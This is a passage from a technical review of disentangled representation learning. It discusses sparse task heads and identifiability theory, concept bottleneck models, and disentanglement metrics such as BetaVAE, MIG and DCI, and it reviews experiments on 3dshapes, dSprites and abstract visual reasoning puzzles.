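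The weights are easier to interpret on the true factors than on the learned features, a difference the accuracy test does not measure. On the true factors, the weights show that the answer depends on scale and ignores hue. On the learned features, a and b have equal weights and both change with hue, so a reader may conclude that hue matters, even though its two contributions cancel. The learned features also make the answer harder to control. Raising scale by one unit requires raising both a and b by one, and raising only a moves the answer by half a unit.

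### When the head may use only a few features

Lachapelle and colleagues then also assume that each task depends on a small subset of the factors. This subset may change from task to task, and the learner does not know which factors it contains. They call such tasks sparse and take the idea from Bengio, Courville and Vincent.

If the head can use only one feature, it makes no error on the true factors, because it can use z₁. On the learned features, the best prediction is ½a or ½b, which do equally well. The error with ½a is z₁ − ½a = ½(z₁ − z₂), which has variance ½. Half the variance of the target therefore stays unexplained, however many training images there are.

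| Features | Limit on the head | Weights | Unexplained variance | What the weights show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁, z₂ | one feature | 1, 0 | 0 | scale matters, hue does not |
| a, b | none | ½, ½ | 0 | two mixed features matter equally |
| a, b | one feature | ½, 0 | ½ | one mixed feature matters |

The head in the last row is easy to read but misrepresents the task, because its answer actually changes with hue. A short list of weights is therefore useful to a reader only if the variables behind it are separate.

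With more factors, limiting how many features the head can use still helps on either representation, because the head has fewer ways to fit noise in a small training set. But the limit can also exclude the best head, WL⁻¹. This head may use many more features than W uses factors if L mixes the factors. The two numbers are equal when L only reorders and rescales, so a limit set at that number doesn't exclude WL⁻¹.

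Disentangled representations have this advantage only if the tasks people set depend on just a few of the factors people name. If the new target were z₁ + z₂, the mixed feature a would predict it perfectly, while a head limited to one true factor would leave half the variance unexplained. Such dependence on few factors is plausible for "is the object large?" and less so for "is the object easy to see?", which may depend on size, colour and background together.

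In practice, training usually replaces the hard limit with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso. After rescaling a and b to variance 1, the head needs a weight of about 0.71 on each, so the penalty is 1.41, compared with 1 on the true factors. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 1 in both cases, so it does not favour the separated factors.

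### How much data a sparse head saves

Lachapelle and colleagues simulated 100 correlated Gaussian factors and a label equal to a weighted sum of some of them plus a little noise. They made the entangled version by multiplying the factors by a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). They fitted lasso and ridge regression on 25 to 150 examples and tested on 1,000.

When 5% of the factors mattered, the lasso on the true factors explained more than half the variance of the test labels after 25 examples, while the lasso on the entangled features and ridge regression on either representation explained almost none. The lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the true factors and 150 on the entangled features. Ridge regression did equally well on both. The lasso's advantage shrank as the share of factors that mattered rose to 80%, and with plentiful examples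 all the methods performed similarly. The simulation used perfectly separated factors and a truly linear task, so it confirms the argument under favourable conditions but does not show how large the gain is on learned latents.

Later theory quantifies the benefit. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, study yes-or-no labels whose probability depends on s out of d Gaussian inputs. A learning method is rotation invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Such a method cannot exploit the relevant inputs' alignment with the given axes. They prove that, with n examples, its expected loss exceeds the best possible by at least the order of (d − 1)/n. They also study a simple method that is not rotation invariant, which writes each weight as a product of two numbers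 and runs gradient descent on both. Its excess loss is at most the order of (s log d)/n.

With 100 inputs, five of them relevant, the two expressions are 99/n and about 23/n. Their ratio is only a rough guide because the constants are unknown. The gap persists even when there are more examples than inputs, but both errors shrink as n grows, which is consistent with the small differences at the largest sample sizes in the simulation. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) had already established a similar gap for sparse linear problems with noise. *Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to representations of medical recordings, where a target that depends on few disentangled features depends on nearly all the rotated features after a dense rotation.

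### How many sparse tasks can separate the factors

The results so far assume that the factors are already separated. Lachapelle and colleagues also prove a converse, that fitting sparse tasks can separate them. Many tasks share one encoder, each task has its own linear head, and no head may use more features than its task has relevant factors. Under the assumptions below, any encoder that fits all the tasks perfectly within this limit is disentangled.

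The proof has three steps.

1. If the tasks vary enough, a perfect fit to all of them forces the learned features to be an invertible linear map of the true factors.
2. Each factor can be paired with a different learned feature that contains it. A task that uses the factor must also use that feature, barring an exact cancellation. The true factors already use up the limit, so a task that does not use the factor cannot afford the paired feature.
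3. Suppose the feature paired with scale also contains hue. A task that needs hue but not scale would have to use this feature, which the second step rules out. If such a task exists for every other factor, the feature can contain only scale.

The result leaves only the order and scaling of the latents undetermined. Unlike the latents in the image-pair theorem, these have no nonlinear distortions, so a weighted sum of factors is also a weighted sum of latents. The distortions are ruled out because the theorem assumes that each task's label depends on a weighted sum of the factors.

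The factors may be correlated, as long as they vary enough to span all their dimensions, and an image need not determine everything about the scene. The demanding assumptions concern the tasks:

- For every factor, the tasks that do not use it must together cover all the others. If scale and hue always matter together, nothing separates them.
- Among tasks that use the same factors, the weights must vary enough that exact cancellations have probability zero. A finite list of weights does not satisfy this.

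The first condition is likely to hold after relatively few tasks if each task's factors are chosen at random. With six factors, each relevant to a task with probability one half, the chance that the condition fails after 30 tasks is at most about 0.5%, according to a bound from Lachapelle and colleagues.

The second condition is harder to meet, as their counterexample shows. It has only three tasks, with targets z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. For some mixed features g₁, g₂ and g₃, these targets equal 2g₁ + 2g₃, 4g₁ + 2g₂ and 4g₂ + 4g₃. Each head still needs only two features, so the owner could fit all three tasks perfectly and still misread every variable. For example, z₁ is 3g₁ − g₂ − g₃, so a fourth task that needed only z₁ would require all three features. The theorem avoids such coincidences by assuming infinitely many tasks, but a real owner may have only a handful.

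### Tests on 3dshapes and miniImageNet

To test the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a sparsity penalty and generated a continuous stream of tasks from 3dshapes. Each task had 50 images, labeled with a randomly weighted sum of some of the six factors, each included with probability one half. They scored disentanglement by pairing each factor with a different learned feature and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

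With uncorrelated factors, the sparse method scored 0.99 and a version with no penalty scored 0.63. With correlations of 0.9 between factors, the sparse method still scored 0.96, compared with 0.79 for the ridge penalty. Linear independent component analysis, applied afterwards to separate the ridge features, got worse as the correlations grew, because it assumes independent factors. Except under very strong penalties, a linear map could recover the true factors from every method's features. The methods differed in whether a person could read the individual features, which would have made little difference to a linear head.

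The sparse method also worked when some of the assumptions were violated. Its scores barely changed when every factor had some weight in every task but most weights were small. Disentanglement fell but stayed reasonably high when factors always appeared in the same pairs. But when every task depended on all six factors, the sparse method did poorly and the ridge version scored higher.

These tasks are artificial. For instance, they treat shape as a number from 0 to 3 that can enter a weighted sum. The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose in practice, because accuracy on held-out images does not indicate which setting separates the factors best.

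Lachapelle and colleagues trained a related method on miniImageNet, a set of photographs for learning from few examples, using tasks with five classes and five examples per class. At a sparsity of around 30%, its accuracy on new tasks was about the same as with dense heads, and it declined as the heads became sparser. Different tasks reused some of the same features. But the photographs have no known factors to compare the features with, so the experiment could not test whether the features match underlying factors.

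Other work relaxes or adapts the theory. Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, also assume that each task uses an unknown subset of factors, and they tested their method on six real-world benchmarks where the data change between training and testing. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) argues that real factors probably violate that theory's independence assumption. It suggests that the good results may instead arise because examples of the same class share the information relevant to the task, which a method can recover even when the factors influence one another. In its synthetic test, classification accuracy reached 0.99 with both linear and nonlinear labels. Good accuracy on new tasks may therefore come from isolating what the task needs, without separating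 every factor.

Several papers keep the first step of the proof, which recovers the factors up to a linear map, but use different methods to separate the individual factors. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) uses the fact that tasks differ in which factors cause the label and which are only associated with it. *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations* (2024) arranges related environments in a tree and favours sparse changes between them. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) applies the lemmas of Lachapelle and colleagues to reward models.

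### Sparse heads on concept layers

The algebra also applies to concept bottlenecks that get their concepts from text. Many recent ones avoid hand annotation by using CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space. The value of a concept such as "has wings" is the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector. A list of k phrases therefore defines a linear map from the d-dimensional image vector to k concept values.

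Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, studied what happens when the k directions are random and stand for nothing. They proved that a dense linear head on these values can reproduce any linear classifier on the original vector once k is at least d. For smaller k, the expected squared error is at most

$$\lambda_{max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where w holds the weights of the original classifier and λ with subscript max is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. When k equals d, the random directions almost surely form an invertible matrix, so the result is the equal-accuracy argument again with that matrix as L. High accuracy with a dense head is thus no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

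The effect appears well before k reaches d. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used 60 random dictionary phrases with 512-dimensional CLIP vectors to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An unpenalised head reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with about 91% for 60 concepts chosen for the task. One likely reason is that separating ten classes takes only a few directions.

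Sparse heads make random concepts much less useful. Srivastava and colleagues compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts, meaning the average number of concepts with nonzero weight per class. With five per class, random directions gave 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while their concept layer, trained with labels from an object detector, gave 88.6%. On bird photographs, the figures were 25.4% and 60.4%. As in the two-feature example, a few random mixtures cannot replace a few relevant concepts.

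A sparse head also makes explanations more faithful. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed only 0.12% of the decisions in their own model, which they had trained to use five, but between 49% and 98% in three earlier models without such a limit. Showing a user the top five concepts of a dense head can leave out much of what determines the answer.

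Sparsity is still an imperfect check on whether concepts are meaningful. With a different image network on the bird photographs, random directions reached 68.9% accuracy at five concepts per class, compared with 53.5% for an earlier concept model and 75.8% for Srivastava and colleagues' own model. Limiting the head also doesn't correct the concept values. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own few concepts. This cut the accuracy of random phrases on CIFAR-10 to 76.5%, while chosen concepts kept 91.6%, but their model still assigned "orange streaks" to a photograph of a kingfisher that had none.

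A sparse head is a sensible first choice for a new task when the concept layer is fixed. If it is far less accurate than a dense head, the units may mix concepts, or the task may need many concepts. Finding out which requires checking the units against concept labels.

### Tasks with many factors and nonlinear heads

When a task needs most of the factors, there is no reason to prefer a sparse head, and the predicted gain in accuracy no longer applies. Separated factors are still easier to read and edit, but an explanation of the head has to include most of them.

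The XOR task on 3dshapes raises a different problem, because it needs only two factors but defeats any linear head. If the yes-or-no variables for shape and scale, s and t, take the values +1 and −1, the label depends on their product. A nonlinear head can compute it from the variables themselves or from their sum and difference, since

$$st = \frac{(s+t)^2 - (s-t)^2}{4}$$

If the representation instead mixes all six factors, the head may need all six features. The case for sparsity therefore seems to extend to nonlinear heads, but Lachapelle and colleagues prove their propositions and theorem only for linear heads and leave the nonlinear case to future work.

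An ordinary neural network would not benefit from the separation by itself. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a network is rotation invariant if its first layer is fully connected, its starting weights have no preferred direction, and it learns by gradient descent. On average over starting weights, such a network does equally well on the separated factors and on any rotation of them. To benefit from the separation, a predictor has to treat the variables individually, as a network with an L1 penalty on its first layer does, or a decision tree that splits on one variable at a time. An experiment that finds no advantage for disentangled latents may therefore reflect the choice of predictor.

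Neural heads can still learn a new task from few examples when the representation is good. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) trained a small nonlinear network on the outputs of a bottleneck that had learned from many tasks. With 100 examples of a new task, the network scored 0.987 in one of the harder tests of generalisation (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is compatible with the rotation result, which compares a representation only with rotated copies of itself.

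Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, extend the theory to tasks that depend on the factors in almost any smooth way. They prove that, without a sparsity constraint, a model that fits the data uses at least as many latents for a task as the task requires. With the constraint, the latents for each task are an invertible function of only that task's true factors. This guarantee applies to each task's group of latents as a whole, so for the XOR task it would keep hue out of the relevant latents but could leave shape and scale mixed together.

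In synthetic tests where a fifth of the latents mattered, the method recovered most of the relevant information and little of the rest. Zheng and colleagues also edited generated pictures of cats to add glasses, a hat or a tie. Edits made with the sparsity penalty changed the intended attribute, while those made without it also changed unrelated features such as colour. The evidence for this difference is a visual comparison. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how many examples the separation needs.

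## New tasks on synthetic images with disentangled representations

The theory in the previous section predicts better accuracy from few examples when a task depends on few factors and the head treats the latents individually. The simplest such task is predicting one factor, such as the wall hue in 3dshapes. Alongside their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues tested whether better separated latents make this task learnable from fewer labelled images.

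"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" covers more than 12,000 models trained on seven image sets, including 3dshapes, dSprites and three versions of dSprites with added colour, noise or a patch of a painting as background. The models came from six methods, all variants of the VAE with ten latents and a modified loss that encourages disentanglement. Each method was run at six regularization strengths with 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

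This spread gave them many representations of the same images, some better separated than others. On each, they trained two kinds of head to predict the factors, logistic regression and boosted decision trees. The trees split on one latent at a time, so they should benefit from separation. On the dSprites variants, heads trained on models with higher disentanglement scores tended to be more accurate. The link was weaker on 3dshapes and weak or absent on the other datasets.

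Locatello and colleagues measured sample efficiency by dividing a head's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers found the same in an extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), which covers more than 14,000 models and eight image sets.

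Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this negative result because their methods did not reliably produce disentangled models. The ratio of accuracy with 100 examples to accuracy with 10,000 can also favor a worse representation. One that has lost most of the information about shape might allow 40% accuracy at both sizes, a perfect ratio of 1. One that allows 70% and then 95% gets only 0.74, although it is better at both sizes. The same problem affects a recent positive result in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), where boosted trees on the new method's 3dshapes latents kept 89.0% of their 10,000-example accuracy with only 100 labels, compared with 86.3% for a rival method.

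The positive link on dSprites is ambiguous too. Heads may have been more accurate because the latents were separate, or because models with high scores also encoded more usable information about the factors. Locatello and colleagues raised this possibility but did not resolve it. Resolving it requires measuring separately the different properties that people call disentanglement.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

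Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, distinguish three properties:

- In a modular representation, each latent carries information about at most one factor.
- In a compact representation, each factor affects only one or a few latents.
- In an explicit representation, a simple predictor, such as a linear one, can recover each factor from all the latents together.

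Eastwood and Williams independently proposed nearly the same criteria under the names disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and later papers use both vocabularies.

The mixed features from the previous section, a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂, are explicit but neither modular nor compact. If two latents store an object's orientation as a sine and a cosine, they are modular and explicit but not fully compact. Ridgeway and Mozer use this example to argue that the definition of disentanglement should not include compactness. If a single latent stored the angle itself, 359° and 1° would be far apart even though the two views are almost identical. But they accept that compactness makes a representation easier to interpret.

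Most studies of disentanglement rely on a few standard scores, which *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) reviews in detail. The BetaVAE score is the test by Higgins and colleagues described earlier, in which a linear classifier predicts which factor two images share. For the FactorVAE score, an experimenter holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and notes which latent varies least relative to its usual spread. The score is high if that latent reliably identifies the fixed factor. DCI disentanglement uses models that predict the factors from the latents to check whether each latent matters for only one factor. These three scores mainly measure modularity.

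Two other scores mainly measure compactness. For each factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) compares the most informative latent with the second most informative, and the SAP score does the same with prediction accuracy. The usual measure of explicitness is how accurately logistic regression predicts the factors.

The scores do not reliably distinguish these properties. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) applied them to artificial representations with known faults. A rotated representation, which is not modular, received a BetaVAE score of 0.96 out of 1, a FactorVAE score of 0.34 and a MIG of 0.17. Another entangled representation received 0.89, 0.83 and 0.18 on the same metrics. A predictor could recover the factors almost perfectly from both. A high BetaVAE score is therefore weak evidence that a representation separates the factors, and a high FactorVAE score can also mislead.

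Ridgeway and Mozer's own modularity score can also look reassuring when it should not. It takes the mutual information m between a latent and each of N factors, and compares the largest value, θ, with the rest:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{f \neq f^*} m_f^2}{\theta^2 (N-1)}$$

where f* is the factor with the largest value. Suppose a 3dshapes latent is equally informative about scale and hue and carries no information about the other four factors. Its score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, yet a person who reads it as scale will often be wrong.

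### Puzzles that compare images

Predicting a single factor is a very simple task. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues built harder tasks modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of dSprites or 3dshapes images with the bottom right image missing, and the solver has to choose it from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant within each row. The same factors are constant in all three rows, but their values may differ from row to row.

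In one 3dshapes puzzle, the first two rows show that wall hue, shape and orientation are the constant factors. The two images in the last row show a cylinder in front of a blue wall, with the corner of the room on the right. The answer is the one candidate with that wall hue, shape and orientation, whatever its size or floor hue. The first two rows are needed because the two images in the last row might also share an object hue by chance. The generator creates the wrong candidates by taking the right answer's factor values and changing some until the candidate no longer fits the pattern.

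The head for this task is a relation network. A frozen encoder turns the eight given images and one candidate a into nine sets of latents, e₁ to e₉. One small network, g, processes each of the 36 pairs, and another, f, turns the sum of the results into a score for the candidate:

$$\text{score}(a) = f\Big(\sum_{i<j} g(e_i, e_j)\Big)$$

The network answers with the highest-scoring candidate, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 17%.

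Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 unsupervised disentanglement models and ten relation networks on each, for 3,600 relation networks in all. Each network trained for 100,000 steps on 32 new puzzles per step. Average accuracy reached about 80% on dSprites and 90% on 3dshapes. Networks that received the true factor values instead of learned latents did well after only a few steps, while networks that learned to process the images from scratch struggled.

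During roughly the first 20,000 steps, accuracy correlated strongly with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, slightly less with DCI disentanglement, and fairly weakly with MIG and SAP. The early gains were thus more closely related to the scores for modularity than to those for compactness. This is plausible for a task that requires comparing two images one factor at a time, but the BetaVAE score can be high even when the latents are rotated, so there may be another explanation.

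By 100,000 steps, no disentanglement score correlated strongly with accuracy, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. With enough examples, a neural network can learn to work with mixed latents, but it can't recover details that the encoder discarded. Reconstruction error mainly distinguished models in the worse half, and reducing it further among the better half brought little benefit.

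Even the early phase uses a lot of examples to label by hand. The first 1,000 steps use 32,000 puzzles, and the first 20,000 use 640,000. These results therefore provide little evidence about a new task with a few hundred labels.

### The same puzzles with weak supervision

The models in that study learned from single unlabelled images, which cannot guarantee that they separate the factors. Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment on 3dshapes with their image-pair method, which separates factors much more reliably. Early in training, encoders with a lower reconstruction loss on the image pairs led to more accurate relation networks. As before, the benefit disappeared as the networks trained on more puzzles.

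An owner can compute the loss without knowing any factor values, so it is useful for choosing among models. It gives less direct evidence for the value of separation than a disentanglement score does, because a low loss also means that the latents retain more information about the images.

The same study also tests a case where separation has a clearer reason to help. Suppose someone trains a head to predict scale using only red labelled objects. The mixed feature a = z₁ + z₂ then predicts scale perfectly, because the hue z₂ never changes. When objects of other hues appear, a also changes with hue and the head makes mistakes. With separate latents, a decision tree gains nothing by splitting on hue, because the hue latent is constant in training.

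Locatello and colleagues trained boosted trees on 10,000 examples that shared one value of a randomly chosen factor and tested them on examples with the other values. The encoder had seen all the values, so only the trees' training examples were biased. Accuracy was lower than on an ordinary test but clearly better than guessing from class frequencies, and it correlated with the disentanglement scores. They call this compelling evidence for disentanglement. The result fits the reasoning above, but they did not compare models in which the factors were equally easy to predict, so explicitness could account for part of the correlation.

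Other work trains the representation on the puzzles themselves. *DAReN* (2021) jointly learns to separate factors and solve the puzzles, and it outperformed earlier methods at both. This suggests that puzzles can provide weak supervision for separation, but it does not show that separated latents transfer to a new task, because training on the puzzles helped shape the latents.

### High accuracy without separate latents

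Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, tested whether solving the puzzles requires disentanglement. They trained 360 disentangling VAEs and 360 models with BYOL, a general-purpose method that learns without labels. BYOL makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains an encoder to give both similar representations. Its objective does not reward encoding one factor per dimension. For each of the 720 encoders, they trained five relation networks and five transformers (the type of network behind most language models) for 10,000 steps each.

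BYOL's best encoders were at least as accurate as the best VAEs. On 3dshapes, they reached 87.1% with relation networks and 88.0% with transformers, compared with 84.8% and 87.0% for the VAEs, but these gaps are smaller than the variation between some of the repeated runs. On dSprites, the corresponding figures were 72.2% and 78.1% for BYOL and 68.7% and 66.4% for the VAEs. However, BYOL's encoders were far less disentangled as measured by MED, a metric related to DCI disentanglement and based on mutual information. On 3dshapes, the best BYOL encoders had MED scores of 0.12 and 0.13, compared with 0.60 and 0.68 for the best VAEs.

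Nai and colleagues then compared how well the scores predict accuracy, and repeated the comparison at matched explicitness. For each encoder, they found the five others with the closest logistic regression accuracy and subtracted their average disentanglement score from its own. The table gives rank correlations with puzzle accuracy for the VAEs with relation networks on 3dshapes, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

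| Score | Mainly measures | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | Matched, 1,000 steps | Matched, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | modularity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| FactorVAE | modularity | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| DCI disentanglement | modularity | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| MIG | compactness | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| SAP | compactness | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
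| Logistic regression | explicitness | 0.57 | 0.86 | – | – |

After 1,000 training steps, the FactorVAE score predicts accuracy about as well as logistic regression. From 2,000 steps on, explicitness is clearly the better predictor. At matched explicitness, separation has a small positive correlation with accuracy early in training and almost none by the end. Nai and colleagues conclude that explicitness, which they call informativeness, accounts for most of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to disentanglement.

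They also explain why van Steenkiste and colleagues found a weaker role for it. The earlier study used logistic regression with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each value of a factor. Such a classifier cannot pick out a middle size from a single size latent, because that takes two cut-offs, so its accuracy can understate how readable the latent is. Nai and colleagues used a version that compares all the values at once. Its accuracy was higher and predicted puzzle accuracy better.

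A more powerful predictor is not always a better measure. When Nai and colleagues used a small neural network instead, it predicted the factors well from almost every representation, so its results no longer distinguished good representations from bad ones. The amount of information found depends heavily on the predictor. In a test in *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework that reports predictability and disentanglement separately, a linear predictor reached 11% accuracy and a five-layer network reached 44% on the same representation.

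The result also fits Ghosh and colleagues' point that separated latents alone do not help an ordinary network. The heads in this study do not strictly meet the conditions for that point, because they were trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Even so, there was little reason to expect a large benefit from modularity alone.

The comparison with BYOL has weaknesses. According to the appendix of *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, BYOL's representations had between 32 and 256 dimensions, while the VAEs' had ten, so BYOL had more room to store the factors. It is also unclear how entangled BYOL's representations are. On 3dshapes, their average FactorVAE score was higher than the VAEs' (96% versus 82%), but their average MIG was lower (8% versus 26%). BYOL's BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are all close to the maximum, so their correlation with accuracy is weak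 evidence about modularity.

Matching for explicitness can also hide a real benefit of training for separation. If that training makes factors easier to recover with a linear predictor, the matched comparison removes the gain. The study therefore shows that separation is unnecessary for high accuracy on these puzzles and adds little once the factors are easy to recover. It leaves open whether training for separation is a good way to make them easy to recover.

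Nai and colleagues found the same pattern with SimSiam, another general-purpose method, and on a second task. In the second task, they measured how much a prediction of one factor changes with another factor that should be irrelevant. Among the VAEs, this dependence had a rank correlation of −0.96 with logistic regression accuracy and −0.60 with the FactorVAE score. They leave other tasks to future work.

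Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) found that training on more varied colours made representations more modular and compact for a shape task, but less so for a colour task. How separated a representation looks can therefore depend on the task. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy data with predefined factors, so results from 3dshapes are limited evidence for either side.

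### Whether people can read the latents

All these experiments measure accuracy. Nobody asked people to name the latents, predict a head's answer from them, or correct a latent and see whether the answer improved. The meaning and control tests have therefore not been done, even on the models with the best scores.

High disentanglement scores do not guarantee readability. The scrambled size latent described earlier, whose value jumps up and down as an object grows, would get perfect MIG and FactorVAE scores because it depends only on size and neither metric is affected by the order of the values.

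## Direct comparisons of the two families

None of the puzzle experiments included a model trained on named concepts, so they cannot show how the two families compare. Two other studies tested both families on the same synthetic images. One compared how many labels each method needs and how much its concepts depend on the task. The other measured what information a concept's value carries besides the concept itself.

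### Concepts from networks trained for different tasks

Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) compared four methods: a concept bottleneck, the CME method described earlier, which extracts concepts from a trained network, an unsupervised VAE, and an autoencoder trained on image pairs. They fitted boosted trees to predict the concepts from the autoencoders' latents. They adapted the bottleneck to concepts with several values by giving each concept its own group of competing units, so that the model cannot label an object as both a square and a heart.

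They kept 36,864 of the dSprites images and 14,000 of the 3dshapes images, and set three tasks that need less and less detail about the concepts:

- Name the shape.
- Say which of two groups the shape belongs to. On dSprites, the groups are hearts and everything else.
- Solve the XOR task from the opening case, with one condition on the shape and one on the scale.

A network can solve the two-group task on dSprites without distinguishing squares from ellipses. If it kept only the information required for the task, the best guess at the shape would be right for every heart and half of the other objects, or two thirds of the images. The XOR task also requires information about whether the object's size is among the three larger or the three smaller of the six sizes. With only that information, the best guess at the exact size would be right a third of the time.

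With concept labels for 500 images, about 1% of the annotations, the extracted concepts became less accurate as the task depended less on their exact values. Task accuracy stayed high throughout, so it did not reveal this decline. The bottleneck in this experiment had concept labels for every image, so its results are an upper limit rather than a like-for-like comparison.

Kazhdan and colleagues trained a new network for each task before extracting its concepts. Their experiment therefore shows how a task affects the concepts available in its own network, but it does not yet test whether concepts from the shape task transfer to the XOR task.

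In a 2020 study, a network trained only to name shapes had no readable variable for scale, which suggests that extracted concepts would not transfer to a different task. The autoencoders should not have this problem, because they are trained without task labels and the same latents are used for all three tasks.

### Labels and factors that change few pixels

Kazhdan and colleagues also trained the bottleneck and the image-pair autoencoder on progressively smaller labelled sets. Both needed labels on almost 40% of the images, about 14,700 for dSprites and 5,600 for 3dshapes, before their average concept accuracy passed 60%. Guessing would average about 15% on the factors that vary in dSprites and 21% on those in 3dshapes, so 60% is well above chance but too low for a person to rely on. With the same amount of labelling, the bottleneck was more accurate, probably because its training rewards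 concept accuracy directly.

This result is not directly comparable with Locatello's finding that labels on at most 0.5% of the images were enough, although it looks much worse. Locatello used labels to supplement many unlabelled images, while Kazhdan and colleagues shrank their labelled training set. Their comparison may also overstate how many labels the autoencoder needs, since it can learn from unlabelled image pairs, though the trees that take its latents as input still need some labels.

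The autoencoder favours factors that change many pixels, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. Kazhdan and colleagues call such factors loud and the others quiet. More labels for those trees would not fix this weakness. The researchers tested for the effect with two versions of dSprites, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions. The positions were ten grid steps apart in one version and adjacent in the other.

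When the positions were far apart, the autoencoder learned the remaining concepts (shape, scale and rotation) much less well. The change affected the bottleneck far less, because its concept loss penalises a wrong shape regardless of how many pixels are involved. Burgess and colleagues' account of the β-VAE also predicts that the latents encode position before finer details.

A change of colour can also have a large or small effect on pixel values. In another version of dSprites, objects were either green or a second colour, which was purple, blue or turquoise. With each colour channel running from 0 to 1, the squared distance from green is 3 for purple, 2 for blue and 0.72 for turquoise. How well the models learned the colour concept depended strongly on the pair of colours. Anyone who relies on an autoencoder therefore has to check separately for factors that change the pixels only slightly,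 since a new task may depend on them.

### The oracle and niche impurity scores

These results all measure concept accuracy, or how often a predicted concept is right. Two models can be equally accurate even if one also stores the object's shape in the variable for its size. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, introduced two scores for this extra information, which they call impurity. They designed the scores to work for both families and for concepts that are correlated in the data.

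The oracle impurity score starts with a grid of predictions. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small neural network learns to predict the true value of concept j from the learned variable for concept i. The grid records each network's AUC, a measure of accuracy that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A second grid, the oracle, comes from the same procedure with the true labels in place of the learned variables. The score is the distance between the two:

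$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \hat{\Pi} - \Pi \rVert_F$$

Here k is the number of concepts, Π with a hat is the grid for the learned variables, and Π is the oracle grid. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences, and the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1. If large objects tend to be red in the data, the true label for size already predicts colour to some degree, and the score measures only differences from that level.

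For two independent concepts, "large" and "round", the oracle grid has 1 for each concept predicting itself and 0.5 elsewhere. If the "large" unit also perfectly predicts whether the object is round, one entry rises from 0.5 to 1 and the score is 0.5. The score is also 0.5 if the "large" unit is pure noise, because one entry falls from 1 to 0.5. The score therefore rises with missing information as well as extra information. It also does not detect the inverted units from the earlier XOR example. The small networks learn to undo the inversion, so those units get a perfect score of 0 even though a person would misread both.

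Information about a concept can also be spread across several variables that each predict it poorly alone. The niche impurity score measures this. For each concept, it excludes the variables whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold (the concept's niche) and measures how well a small network can predict the concept from the rest. The score is the AUC averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 means the network does no better than chance with the remaining variables, and 1 means it predicts the concepts perfectly.

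### A constructed case that standard scores miss

To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two sets of concept values by hand for 3,000 examples with five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure set, a true concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1, and a false one gets a value between 0 and 0.05. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts. For instance, a value between 0.950 and 0.953 means that the concept is true and the other four are false. Anyone who knows how the slots are assigned can therefore read all five concepts from any one variable.

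| Score | Better when | Pure set | Impure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | lower | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity | lower | 66.3% | 72.4% |
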